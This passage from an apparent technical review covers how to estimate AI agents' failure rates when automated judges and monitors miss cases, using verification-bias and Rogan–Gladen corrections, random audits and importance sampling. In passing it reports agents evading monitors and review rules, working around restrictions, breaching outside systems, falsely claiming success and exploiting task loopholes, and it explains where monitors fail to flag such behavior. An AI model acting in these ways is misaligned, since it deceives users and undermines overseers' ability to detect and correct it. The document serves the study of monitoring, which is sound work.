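where $r$ is the judge's recall and $\theta$ is the true rate. An estimate of 1.9% would then mean a true rate of 2.1% if recall is 90%, and 3.8% if it is 50%. (Revising the rubric is less strictly one-sided, since new wording could also make the judge mark more sessions. But revisions that respond mainly to false alarms will tend to make it stricter.)

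Checking the positives first makes sense when failures are rare, because false alarms can easily outnumber misses. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues treat any unexpected rise in measured violations as suspect, and have experts review the positives that most influence the estimate before they accept it. But they also estimate the false-alarm rate and recall on random subsamples, which can reveal misses.

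With Transluce's marks, a similar two-sided check would take fairly little work. The marks divide the sessions not marked severe into three strata: behavior present but not severe, tough calls, and clearly fine. Reviewers could sample heavily from the doubtful strata, where most missed severe cases probably are, and weight the results accordingly. They would still need to label some of the sessions that looked fine. Transluce found that misleading omissions were harder to detect than false statements, because the judge has to check the whole transcript to establish that something was left out.

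The rates also depend heavily on whose sessions are included. A single user accounted for almost half of the severe monitor-evasion cases, possibly because that user's projects had explicit review rules that the agents could break. Many other sessions involved no review or monitoring, so an agent had nothing to evade. A company that requires review of every change could therefore see a much higher rate with the same agents.

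### Verification bias

Medical researchers have long known that checking mainly a test's positive results is misleading, and they call the resulting error verification bias. For example, doctors usually order a biopsy only after a suspicious scan, so a study that uses biopsy results to judge the scan will include few of the patients whose cancer the scan missed.

Precision, the share of a judge's flags that are correct, depends only on flagged cases, so reviewing all of them, or a random sample, is enough to estimate it. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* notes that this works when the test result alone determines who gets checked, and that other reasons for checking can bias the estimate. If reviewers open the worst-looking alerts first and never finish the rest, precision will probably look too high. Mixing staged tests in with real alerts can have the same effect.

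Recall also depends on the failures the judge did not flag. In the pool of 10,000, a team that reviews 200 flagged and 200 passed outputs will find, on average, 80 failures among the flagged outputs and 4 among the passed ones. If the team computed recall from those 84 failures alone, it would get 95%, but the judge's true recall is about 63%. If the team reviewed only flagged outputs, it would get 100% no matter how many failures the judge had missed.

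Begg and Greenes published the standard correction in 1983. It scales the failures found in each group up to the size of the group. With $N_f$ flagged and $N_u$ unflagged outputs, and $p_f$ and $p_u$ as the shares of reviewed outputs in each group that are failures, the corrected recall is

$$\hat r = \frac{N_f\,p_f}{N_f\,p_f + N_u\,p_u}.$$

Cronin and Vickers (2008) give an example with 500 patients in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*. A scan looks abnormal in 100 of them. Of these, 75 have a biopsy, and 50 of those turn out to have cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy and 5 of those have cancer. Recall among the patients with biopsies is 50 out of 55, or 91%. Applying the cancer rate among biopsied patients in each group to the whole group gives about 67 cancers with abnormal scans and 50 with normal ones, so the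 corrected recall is 57%.

The correction assumes that, among patients with the same test result, the chance of a biopsy doesn't depend on whether the patient has cancer. Choosing patients at random within each group guarantees this. If a company reviewed unflagged sessions only when an employee complained, the assumption would fail, because people complain about sessions that went visibly wrong. The reviewed sessions would have a far higher share of failures than unflagged sessions in general, and the correction would make recall look much too low.

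With no reviews of unflagged outputs, $p_u$ is unknown and the correction can't be calculated. A handful of reviews may be little better. In *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures*, Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues (2022) analyzed a prostate cancer study in which 220 participants tested negative on all three screening tests and had no biopsy. Only one other participant with three negative results had a biopsy, because a computer system had spotted a lesion on the scan. The correction as written makes that biopsy represent all 220 people. If it had found cancer, the formula would have counted all 220 as missed cases. Day and colleagues recommend checking a random share of the people who test negative.

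Even with random checks, the corrected figure is very unstable when there are few misses. In the example with 500 patients, finding 2 cancers instead of 5 among the 40 normal scans would raise the corrected recall from 57% to 77%. Finding 1 would raise it to 87%, and finding none to 100%. Cronin and Vickers describe a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected recall of 100% because it had found no missed cases. One missed case would have reduced the figure to 70%.

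Where the checks go matters more than how many there are. Cronin and Vickers simulated screening studies of 5,000 people and calculated a standard measure of how well the test's scores separated sick people from healthy ones. When 10% of people were checked, spread fairly evenly across the scores, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 93% of the time. When 60% were checked, but almost none of them had scores in the lowest 40%, the intervals contained it only 67% of the time.

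### Evidence offered for recall

OpenAI says its monitor flagged every session that employees had separately reported, and found other incidents that might have gone unnoticed. A monitor can do both and still miss most failures. Suppose there are 1,000 failures, 100 obvious and 900 subtle. The monitor catches all the obvious ones and a fifth of the subtle ones, 280 in total. Employees report 30 of the obvious ones. The monitor has then flagged every reported failure and found 250 more, but its recall is 28%.

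The problem with capture-recapture recurs here, because the failures that people report may also be the easiest for the monitor to catch. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues found that the measured share of views going to violating content correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports, which suggests that reports are a poor guide to how common violations are overall. They point out that some users don't report harmful content they were looking for. Similarly, an employee might not report an agent that broke a rule but finished the job.

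Other tests measure recall on cases that somebody had already found or built. Tarre reports that the monitor scored perfectly on an evaluation in which an agent tries to sabotage code, though OpenAI says this is easier in several respects than monitoring real use. OpenAI also replayed a small set of known incidents with new safeguards, which missed only cases judged low-severity (*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, 2026). After the July incident, OpenAI concluded that its current monitor would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents breached outside systems. But its investigators had used what they learned from the incident to improve the monitor's recall for that type of behavior. These results are good evidence that the monitor can recognize known problems, but much weaker evidence about problems nobody has noticed yet.

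OpenAI acknowledges that it can't yet confidently measure how often the monitor misses failures in real traffic, and says that doing so will take more targeted evaluations and red-teaming, meaning staged attempts to cause failures. Unlike random reviews, staging lets the team create as many rare and severe failures as it needs. But staged cases give an estimate of recall for ordinary use only if real failures resemble them.

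### What a random audit adds

A company can estimate how many failures the monitor misses by having people read a random sample of unflagged sessions. Lawyers do the same when software helps them search for relevant documents in a court case. They call the share of relevant documents in the unreviewed set "elusion". *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* describes how the field became fixated on samples of 2,399 documents, which are enough to estimate elusion to within 2 percentage points with 95% confidence.

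That margin is useless for rare failures, since 2% of 20 million sessions is 400,000. It is widest when about half the documents are relevant, and a sample with no failures supports a much tighter limit. If reviewers read 3,000 random unflagged sessions and find no failures, the rule of three puts the upper limit at 0.1%, which still allows up to 20,000 failures among 20 million sessions. The table shows what reviewers could conclude from audits of different sizes if they found no failures. The last column assumes that 500 of the 1,000 flagged sessions were real failures.

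| Random unflagged sessions reviewed, with no failures found | Failures that could remain among 20 million | Lowest recall consistent with the audit |
|---|---|---|
| 2,399 | 25,000 | 2.0% |
| 3,000 | 20,000 | 2.4% |
| 60,000 | 1,000 | 33% |
| 600,000 | 100 | 83% |

An audit of 3,000 sessions therefore can't show that the monitor has good recall for failures this rare. Establishing a recall of even one-third would take 60,000 reviews, or 10,000 hours at ten minutes each.

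Even a small random audit can reveal that a monitor is missing many failures. OpenAI's rate of moderate alerts was several hundred times lower than Transluce's rates of severe misbehavior. The two organizations used different definitions and thresholds and studied different users, so the gap alone doesn't show that either figure is wrong. But if severe monitor evasion, as Transluce defines it, were as common in OpenAI's sessions as in Transluce's survey, 3,000 random sessions would contain about 57 cases. If reviewers applied Transluce's rubric to those sessions and found none, they could confidently rule out a rate that high.

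The team should report the upper limit as well as the number of failures found. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, considers a search that returns 1,000 relevant documents and misses 3,000 among the 100,000 documents it does not return, so its true recall is 25%. If reviewers sample 100 documents from each group, the estimated recall averages 31%, and about one time in 20 they find nothing relevant in the unreturned group and estimate 100%. Webber warns that people who evaluate their own search this way have a perverse incentive to take a smaller sample, which is less likely to contain a missed document. Reporting an interval removes much of that incentive, because a smaller sample makes the interval wider. Webber's recommended method starts by assuming that each group could contain both relevant and irrelevant documents, so it never treats a sample with no relevant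 documents as proof that the group has none.

Random audits also let people compare failure rates over time. If OpenAI improves its monitor and the number of alerts doubles, the agents may be behaving worse, or the monitor may just be catching more. At Pinterest, the estimate corrects for the enforcement scores' effect on the sample, so Dobi and colleagues can compare estimates from before and after a change in the enforcement thresholds.

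### Review meant to stop incidents

OpenAI built its monitor to catch incidents and respond to them, so it makes sense to spend nearly all the reviewers' time on flagged sessions. If the monitor had missed 2,000 failures among 20 million sessions, reviewing 3,000 random sessions would have only about a one-in-four chance of finding any of them. Reviewing flagged sessions can also lead directly to improvements. In one case Tarre describes, OpenAI found that its own instructions had encouraged an agent to work around a restriction, and rewriting them made similar incidents less frequent.

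This purpose also requires speed, which a random audit can't provide. Since the July incident, the most severe alerts have gone straight to researchers and security engineers. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Random reviews would also expose the conversations of employees whose agents did nothing wrong, whereas reviewers now see only suspicious conversations.

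These are good reasons to put flagged sessions first, but they don't make recall less important. A monitor can't stop an incident it doesn't flag, so even a company that cares only about prevention needs to know which kinds of failure the monitor misses. Staged tests can show this, but only for the kinds of failure the company has thought of. A small random audit takes some time and reduces privacy somewhat, but it could uncover a common failure that nobody thought to test for.

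## What automated judges miss in two studies of agents

Two 2026 studies of agents measured how many failures automated judges miss. Both identified failures without relying on the judges' flags. In one, people read the agent's conversations in full, and in the other, programs checked whether the agent had actually done its task. The judges did badly in both studies, but for different reasons.

### Bug notes that the gate ignored

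*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studies an agent that takes food and drink orders for a Singapore coffee brand. The agent searches the menu, fills a cart and is supposed to place the order only after the customer confirms it. A script generated the test conversations, most of them with five to nine customer turns. A language-model judge passes or fails each conversation on intent, brand voice and personalization, and can note a suspected bug. A separate automated gate passes or fails the conversation as a whole.

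Human reviewers then read the conversations and the agent's actions. In one batch they found 9 recurring problems, and the automated system had caught only 2 of them. They also confirmed 23 defects in a batch of 100 conversations, all of which the gate had passed. Reviewers can spot many of the missed problems only by comparing several turns. For example, the agent might ignore a customer's confirmation or add items to the cart that nobody ordered.

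In a set of 220 conversations, the judge left bug notes on 125, and 114 of those notes described problems with the confirmation step or the cart. Its rubric had no category for such problems, so it filed 113 of the 114 under brand voice. These notes did not affect the gate, which fails a conversation only if the agent crashes, gives no response or breaks a hard-coded rule. In an earlier set of 381 conversations, the gate failed 121, all because the agent had not responded.

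The zero therefore mostly reflects how the developers connected the system rather than what the judge could detect. Connecting the notes to the gate may not be an easy fix, because Zhang and colleagues did not measure how many of the notes were right. When two annotators independently read a sample of 80 conversations, one found defects in 15 (19%) and the other in 9 (11%), while the judge wrote notes on 57% of the 220 conversations. If the two sets of conversations are similar, many of the notes may be false alarms. The annotators agreed on only 8 defective conversations, so people were missing defects too.

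The recall figures are rough, with a 95% interval of 6% to 55% for 2 out of 9. The batches overlap, because the 100 conversations include those in which reviewers found the 9 problems. Since the gate passed all 100, the 2 problems the system caught must have come from a separate log of the judge's low scores. The batches also count different things (recurring problems in one, individual defects in the other), so averaging their recall figures would make little sense. All the data come from one product, and the script was weighted toward complicated conversations of the kind the system handles worst, so recall could be higher with ordinary customers.

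### Agents that claim success

An agent can also fail while telling the user that everything went well. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, calls this false success and looks for it in 9,876 runs of tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. A program judges each run by comparing the final state of the company's database with the state the task requires, so the agent's claims don't affect the result. By this test, 1,730 runs failed.

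Advani searched each failed run's closing message for phrases such as "successfully" or "I cannot" to separate false successes from honest failures. This gave 616 false successes, 753 honest failures and 361 unclear cases. Human review confirmed 91.5% of the 200 labels checked. False successes made up almost half of the failures in the airline and shop tasks but only 3% in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently.

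Five language models then judged a sample of runs, using several prompts. Advani scored them by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that a judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen true success, with ties counting as half. A judge that guesses at random scores about 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1.

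The best result was 0.640, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 without the agent's closing message. Giving it the full task specification did not help (0.632). Confident language seems to have made the judges rate runs as less suspicious. They usually rated honest failures as more suspicious than false successes, so a team that sent the most suspicious runs to human review would mostly review runs in which the agent had already reported failure. All five judges are older than today's strongest models, which might do better.

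Much simpler classifiers did better. They count words and word pairs, and learn from labeled runs which ones are typical of false success. A version based on decision trees reached an AUROC of 0.83 on tasks outside its training data. But it depends on the vocabulary of each business. When Advani trained it on the airline and tested it on the shop, or vice versa, AUROC fell to about 0.67.

A similar classifier reached 0.95 on AppWorld, a benchmark in which coding agents use simulated apps for tasks such as shopping and payments. In AppWorld, the agent records in a database whether it thinks it succeeded, and the classifier had to separate failed runs marked as successes from failed runs marked as failures. A monitor could do that perfectly by reading the agent's own record. The test contained no true successes, so it didn't measure whether the classifier could tell false successes from true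 ones, which is the hard part.

### Why a better ranking gives no failure rate

The table shows the share of false successes that the tau2-bench classifier and the best judge caught when reviewers read only the most suspicious runs.

| Share of runs reviewed | Classifier's recall | Classifier's precision | Judge's recall | Judge's precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51% | 72% | 6% | 56% |
| 10% | 72% | 50% | 13% | 58% |
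| 20% | 89% | 31% | 25% | 55% |

Advani concludes that the classifier finds 4 to 8 times as many false successes as the judge for the same number of reviews. But the two methods had different test sets, and the figures imply that about 7% of runs in the classifier's set were false successes, compared with about 45% in the judge's. Adjusting the judge's results to a 7% rate changes the classifier's advantage only slightly, to roughly 3 to 7 times, but with 10% of runs reviewed, the judge's precision would fall from 58% to about 11%.

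The classifier's reported recall probably overstates how well it would do on new tasks. The figures in the table imply an AUROC of about 0.91. That is closer to the 0.94 it scored on an easier test, where the same tasks could appear in training and testing, than to the 0.83 it scored on new tasks. If the scores follow bell curves, a classifier with an AUROC of 0.83 would catch about 45% of false successes with 10% of runs reviewed, which is still far better than the judge.

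The most suspicious runs, like any other set of flagged outputs, don't show how common failures are. If 700 of 10,000 runs are false successes, the top 1,000 would contain 504 of them, so the false-success rate would be 50% among flagged runs but 7% overall. A rule that flags the top tenth would still flag 1,000 runs even if only 70 of the 10,000 were false successes. AUROC doesn't measure how common failures are either, because it compares one failure with one success at a time and so doesn't depend on how many of each there are.

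The team still has to sample the other 9,000 runs, but the ranking can make the estimate more precise. Sampling separately from the top 1,000 and the rest, in proportion to the size of each group, would reduce the estimate's variance by about a third compared with a simple random sample.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If a team knows how often its judge makes each kind of mistake, it can work backward from the judge's count to the true rate. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. Let $r$ be the judge's recall and $c$ its specificity, the share of good outputs that it passes. If the true failure rate is $\theta$, the share of outputs that the judge flags is

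$$p = \theta r + (1-\theta)(1-c).$$

The first part is the failures it catches and the second is its false alarms. Solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\hat\theta_{RG} = \frac{p + c - 1}{r + c - 1}.$$

The judge in the running example flags 8% of outputs, catches 320 of 504 failures ($r = 0.635$) and passes 9,016 of 9,496 good outputs ($c = 0.949$). With unrounded values of $r$ and $c$, the numerator is 0.0295 and the denominator is 0.584, which gives the true rate of 5.04%.

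The denominator, called Youden's index or $J$, is the judge's recall minus its false-alarm rate. It measures how much the flag rate changes with the failure rate. Suppose a judge flags 30% of failures and 25% of good outputs, so $J$ is 0.05. Its flag rate would be 25% if nothing failed and 30% if everything did, so a one-point error in the flag rate moves the corrected estimate by 20 points. If the judge is no better than chance, $J$ is zero and the formula is undefined.

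The correction also fails if the judge flags nothing. The numerator is then $c - 1$, which is zero or negative, so the corrected rate cannot be above zero when $J$ is positive. For the ordering agent's gate, which let every defect through, the formula becomes zero divided by zero. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the absence of flags from a gate puts no limit on the true failure rate.

This is right when recall is unknown. If the team knew that the gate caught 20% of defective conversations, 100 conversations without a flag would put the upper limit on the failure rate at about 15%, by the rule of three. But the gate's recall for these defects may be zero, in which case the absence of flags is not evidence about the failure rate.

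Zhang and colleagues also give an example for a gate that flags some failures. With a flag rate of 10% and a recall of 20%, the true failure rate is 50% if the gate raises no false alarms, but 33% if its specificity is 95%. They present these figures only as an illustration, because they had not measured specificity and had calculated their recall of about 20% over recurring problems instead of conversations.

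Specificity matters most when failures are rare. In the running example, a one-point error in specificity moves the estimate by 1.6 points, while a one-point error in recall moves it by less than 0.1. If the true rate were 0.1%, a half-point error in specificity would move the estimate by more than eight times that rate. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which looks for cases of pregnancy and fetal harm in police crash reports, has this problem because only about one report in a thousand is such a case. It applies the correction only within a group of reports where cases are about a thousand times more common.

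The formula sometimes gives impossible values. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) had only three labels for estimating specificity on a film dataset, and three of its four corrected rates for that dataset were below zero. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), which tests judges under different conditions, 30 of 35 corrected accuracy figures were above 100%. For 28 of them, the whole confidence interval was above 100%, so random error is unlikely to be the only cause.

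*ScopeBench* (2026) tests whether agents stay within the limits they are given. Its main results are the violations that a program can verify and an estimate that adds the judge's raw flags. It reports a rate corrected for the judge's errors only as a check on how much those errors could matter.

### What the correction costs in human labels

A team has to estimate recall and specificity from a human-labeled calibration set, which must include outputs that the judge passed, to avoid verification bias. Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that allows for random error in both the judge's flag rate and the calibration labels. If the judge has graded a very large number of outputs, only the calibration error remains:

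$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta_{RG}) \approx \frac{1}{J^2}\left\{(1-\theta)^2\,\frac{c(1-c)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\frac{r(1-r)}{m_1}\right\}.$$

Here $m_0$ is the number of good outputs in the calibration set and $m_1$ the number of failures. The interval also adds one imaginary correct verdict and one imaginary error to each group, so a judge with no observed errors doesn't count as perfect.

Lee and colleagues tested the interval on Chatbot Arena by estimating how often people preferred each of six models. The nominal 95% intervals contained the true value in 95% to 99% of runs, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide. In another example, about 200 calibration labels were enough for an interval less than 10 percentage points wide, but the corrected rate was exactly zero, so truncating the interval at zero removed its lower half.

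Comparing two systems takes even more labels, because both estimates are uncertain. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) used 48 calibration labels for each of two groups, and the interval for the corrected difference ran from −14.6 to +19.7 points.

For rare failures, the corrected estimate can be less precise than one made without the judge. In the running example, labeling 400 randomly chosen outputs gives about 20 failures and 380 good outputs. The formula then gives a standard error of about 2 points, almost twice the 1.07 from the same labels without the judge. This is because the correction uses the labels only to estimate the judge's error rates and does not use the number of failures among the 400 outputs.

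Lee and colleagues worked out when the judge is worth using, assuming equal recall and specificity and a large calibration set. If both are 90%, the correction gives a better estimate than human labels alone only for failure rates between about 17% and 83%. For the correction to help at a failure rate of 5%, recall and specificity would both have to be about 96%, and at 1%, about 99%.

They also propose using a small pilot to decide how many failures and good outputs to label. This makes little difference in the running example, where even the best split leaves the standard error at about 2 points. A team also can't choose to label more failures unless it already knows which outputs failed.

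The correction is most useful when the labels come from an older dataset with a different failure rate. Lee and colleagues ran simulations in which such labels biased prediction-powered inference but not the Rogan–Gladen estimate. But the correction works only if the judge's recall and specificity are the same on the older dataset and the new one.

### One calibration for several models

A judge's error rates can differ between models, so rates measured on one model may give a wrong failure estimate for another. Suppose a team calibrates the judge in the running example and then uses it on a second model that also fails 5.04% of the time. The judge's recall is the same, but it wrongly flags 8% of the second model's good outputs instead of 5%, perhaps because they are longer. It flags 10.8% of the outputs overall, from which the old calibration would give a failure rate of 9.8%, making the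 second model look almost twice as unreliable as the first.

In general, if the judge's recall and specificity on the new model are $r'$ and $c'$, the bias is

$$\frac{\theta(r'-r) + (1-\theta)(c-c')}{J}.$$

More calibration labels from the first model don't reduce this bias. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how large it can get. Two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered questions from MMLU-Pro, and a judge, Mistral Large, decided whether their reasoning led to the correct answer. The table gives Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points, with 95% intervals in parentheses. The shared calibration used only Qwen's answers.

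| Estimate of the gap | Math | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True gap | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Judge's raw verdicts | −4.6 | −12.7 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared calibration | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate calibration | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| Prediction-powered inference, separate labels | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

In biology, Gemma was more accurate than Qwen, but the shared calibration estimated that it was far less accurate, with an interval that excluded the true value. The judge accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's. The correction treated the extra rejections as wrong answers and estimated Gemma's accuracy at 24%, when it was 77%.

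Separate calibration avoided the confident error, but its interval was more than 100 points wide because $J$ was only 0.09 for Gemma. Prediction-powered inference did better with the same total number of labels as the shared calibration. It doesn't divide by $J$, so it relies mostly on the human labels when the judge is poor. Its interval in biology still narrowly excluded the true gap.

Fiedler recommends reporting $J$ for each model and the difference between them. In biology this would have been a clear warning, since $J$ was 0.38 for Qwen. In math the difference was small enough to be due to chance, but the shared calibration still gave a confident wrong answer. The check also requires labels for both models, so a team would lose much of the reduction in labeling work that made a shared calibration attractive.

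Agents may make the problem worse because they differ in how they work. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an earlier analysis of web agents in which three judges recognized 84% to 88% of successes in the shortest runs but only 18% to 48% in the longest. An agent that takes more steps to reach the same result would look less successful.

In their partly simulated test with four agents, Ameur and colleagues corrected every agent's score with the same recall and specificity. The bias reached 24.5 points, and the correction never ranked the four agents correctly in 250 attempts. The bias stayed below 0.3 points when the team instead corrected the judge using human labels from a random sample of each agent's runs.

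A team could try to calibrate separately for each type of run. Ameur and colleagues divided runs into 48 types by length, task and use of tools. With 4,800 calibration labels, about a fifth of the runs still belonged to types with too few labels, and the average error was 7.7 points. Random review of 12% of the runs kept the average error at about 2 points.

Recall also depends on the kind of failure. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model to detect insecure code. The model caught every case of insecure code in the test, but only 14% of the cases in which a coding model had exploited a loophole in its task. Its overall recall would depend almost entirely on the mix of failures, so a figure from one mix could be badly wrong for another.

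### Limiting the judge's possible error rates

The Rogan–Gladen formula treats the estimated recall and specificity as exact. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, instead estimate the failure rate together with the judge's recall and false-alarm rate. Their method, constrained maximum likelihood, finds the three values that best explain both a small set with human and judge labels and a much larger set with judge labels only. It considers only values of recall and the false-alarm rate within a 75% interval calculated from the human labels.

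With 400 random labels in the running example, the judge would catch about 13 of 20 failures and wrongly flag about 19 of 380 good outputs. The method would then limit recall and the false-alarm rate to their 75% intervals, roughly 52–75% and 4–6.5%. This keeps an unlucky sample from producing implausible estimates. But a 75% interval misses the true value about a quarter of the time, and the estimate is then biased. Shen and colleagues accept some bias in exchange for lower variance.

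In tests on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot responses, the method reduced MSE by up to about 9% compared with other unstratified methods, including prediction-powered inference. Applying it separately within bins of judge confidence reduced MSE by up to about 23% on the comments and 30% on the responses, compared with the best alternative tested. The gains were largest when human labels were scarce. With more labels, narrow limits can make the estimates worse, because variance shrinks but the bias from a wrong fixed limit remains.

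Shen and colleagues also calculated that, for small errors, a mistake in the false-alarm rate shifts the estimate $(1-\theta)/\theta$ times as much as an equal mistake in recall, where $\theta$ is the failure rate. That is 19 times as much at a 5% failure rate and 999 times as much at 0.1%.

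## Measuring failures that almost never occur

A model with "five nines" reliability is right 99.999% of the time and fails once in 100,000 attempts. At that rate, even a tiny error in a judge's measured false-alarm rate would overwhelm the Rogan–Gladen correction. Random testing doesn't help much either, because it takes about ten million tests to get a standard error of a tenth of the failure rate. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, reduce this number with importance sampling. They test the inputs that seem most likely to cause failures more often than random testing would, then give each result less weight by the same factor. (LURE applies the same idea to outputs drawn one at a time from a fixed pool.)

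### How failures cluster

The tests use nine templates based on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Each template has blanks for details such as names and quantities, and filling them in produces about 100,000 versions of the problem. A formula gives the correct answer to each version, so a program does all the grading. The model answers each question between 4 and 24 times, and the result counts as a failure only if the most common answer is wrong or there is a tie, which is rarer than a single wrong answer.

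Kim and colleagues found that a few details of the problems caused most of the failures. On a problem about counting a juggler's blue golf balls, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, set to low reasoning effort, made 82% of its mistakes when the blue share was 2/7, one of 31 fractions in the template. In one answer it calculated 2/7 of 84 as 12 instead of 24. On a problem about sweetened drinks, Qwen2.5-Math-7B made 86% of its mistakes when the recipe's ratio had exactly one part water, because it unnecessarily converted cups to teaspoons. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the reported figures imply that nearly all failures on a fruit-harvest problem involved multiplying 35 by 43.

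Taking more votes per question makes failures more clustered. Random errors rarely make up a majority of the votes, so most of the remaining failures are on questions that the model consistently gets wrong.

### Learning what to test more often

Kim and colleagues find these clusters with the cross-entropy method. The method chooses test questions using a set of probabilities, called the proposal, which at first makes every value of every blank equally likely. In each of ten rounds, it draws questions from the current proposal and keeps the ones the model fails. It calculates each value's share of those failures, correcting for how often it drew that value, and then moves the proposal a tenth of the way toward those shares.

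In the juggling problem, the proposal initially gives 2/7 a probability of 3.2%. If 2/7 accounts for 82% of failures, that probability rises to about 11% after one round and 54% after ten. A round with no failures leaves the proposal unchanged.

The weights then recover the original failure rate. Let $P(Z)$ be the original probability of question $Z$ and $Q(Z)$ its probability under the proposal. If $Z_i$ is the question in test $i$ and $F$ is the set of tests that the model fails, the estimate from $n$ tests is

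$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in F} \frac{P(Z_i)}{Q(Z_i)}.$$

As with any such weighting, a failure on a question that the proposal rarely chooses gets a very large weight. To limit these weights, Kim and colleagues use a defensive mixture, which draws a fixed share $\lambda$ of the tests from the original distribution:

$$\tilde Q(Z) = (1-\lambda)\,Q(Z) + \lambda P(Z), \qquad \frac{P(Z)}{\tilde Q(Z)} \le \frac{1}{\lambda}.$$

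Suppose the learned proposal samples a question at one-fiftieth of its original rate, so that a failure on it would have a weight of 50. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the question's chance becomes $0.9 \times 0.02 + 0.1 = 0.118$ times the original, and the weight falls to about 8.5. The maximum weight is 10, for a question that the proposal never samples, which is the same limit as in YouTube's video sampling. A question that the proposal makes 20 times as likely is still 18.1 times as likely after mixing, so limiting the weights only slightly reduces the oversampling.

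A limit on the weights doesn't guarantee a precise estimate. Suppose the failure rate on the juggling problem is 0.05%, close to the measured rate with 16 votes, and the cluster at 2/7 is the only pattern in the failures. The table shows the results of 10,000 tests. The estimate in every row is right on average.

| Share of tests that use 2/7 | Failures found | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
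| 3.2% (random testing) | 5 | 0.022 |
| 28% (the best share) | 36 | 0.013 |
| 50% | 64 | 0.014 |
| 82% | 104 | 0.022 |
| 90% (the most that $\lambda = 0.1$ allows) | 115 | 0.030 |

If the team runs 82% of its tests on the cluster, it finds 20 times as many failures as it would with random testing, but its estimate of the failure rate is no more precise. About 85% of samples drawn this way would contain no failures from outside the cluster, and the estimates from those samples would average 0.041%.

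The cross-entropy method's target is this same 82%, because the method is designed to match each value's share of the tests to its share of the failures. As in active testing, that target is too extreme unless the team can predict exactly which questions will fail. In this example, taking only ten small steps helps because they stop well short of the target. More votes also help, because each question then fails almost always or almost never.

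### Error rates and savings

The next table gives some of the results with 16 votes per question and $\lambda = 0.1$. The last column shows how many times more questions random testing would need for a confidence interval of the same width.

| Model | Problem | Failure rate | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | Length of a fish | 0.025% | 3.8 times |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Length of a fish | 0.033% | 5.3 times |
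| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Length of a fish | 0.061% | 16 times |
| gpt-oss-20b | Juggling | 0.052% | 2.8 times |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Fruit harvest | 0.095% | 156 times |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Popcorn | 2.6% | None |

The 156-fold saving is exceptional. On the same fruit problem, it fell to about 85-fold with $\lambda = 0.3$ and was at most about 3.5-fold with eight votes. For every other pairing of a model and a problem, the saving was at most about 17-fold. Kim and colleagues also calculated each saving at the best settings among those whose 99% intervals contained the true rate in at least 98 of 100 repeats. A team that ran the method once could not choose its settings this way.

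No measured failure rate was as low as one in 100,000, despite the title. The lowest was 0.017%, for gpt-oss-20b on the fish problem with 24 votes. On several problems a model never failed, so Kim and colleagues could give only an upper limit, 0.00053%. They calculated that limit as if a million draws were independent, but the draws reused 16 to 40 stored answers per question, so the limit is probably too low.

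### When a person has to grade

Automatic grading makes very large samples practical. For Qwen on the fish problem, a standard error of 1% of the failure rate took about a million graded questions, even with the 16-fold reduction in sample size. For a standard error of 20% of the failure rate, random testing would need about 41,000 labels, and the same reduction would bring that down to about 2,500.

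But the method can't learn until it finds a failure. That takes about 1,600 random tests on average at Qwen's failure rate of 0.061%, and 100,000 at a rate of one in 100,000. A team that relies on human reviewers therefore needs another source for its first proposal, such as a judge's scores. Real conversations also don't come with labeled blanks, so the team would have to find its own way to group them. The reviewers would also have to be extremely accurate, because wrongly failing one good answer in 1,000 would add about 0.1 percentage points to the estimate, which is more than Qwen's entire failure rate.

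Database researchers had already studied how to find rare items with few human labels. *In Search of an Entity Resolution OASIS* (Marchant and Rubinstein, 2017) evaluated software that looks for records in two databases that describe the same thing, such as a product sold by two shops. One test pool had 676,267 pairs of records and only 200 true matches, so a random sample of 5,000 pairs would typically contain one or two. The paper estimated the F-measure, which combines precision and recall, rather than a failure rate, and used the datasets' known answers to simulate human labelers.

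Their method, OASIS, divides the pairs into strata by the software's similarity score, usually 30 to 60 of them. It uses the average score in each stratum as a first guess at the share of true matches. It then draws one pair at a time from a randomly chosen stratum, favoring strata where labels should improve the estimate most. After each label, it updates its guess for that stratum and the sampling probabilities.

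OASIS also uses a defensive mixture, but in the experiments only one draw in 1,000 came from the uniform distribution, so a weight could reach 1,000. Even this small share of uniform draws is enough to prove that the estimate approaches the true value as labels accumulate, but it does little to keep large weights from distorting an estimate based on a small sample.

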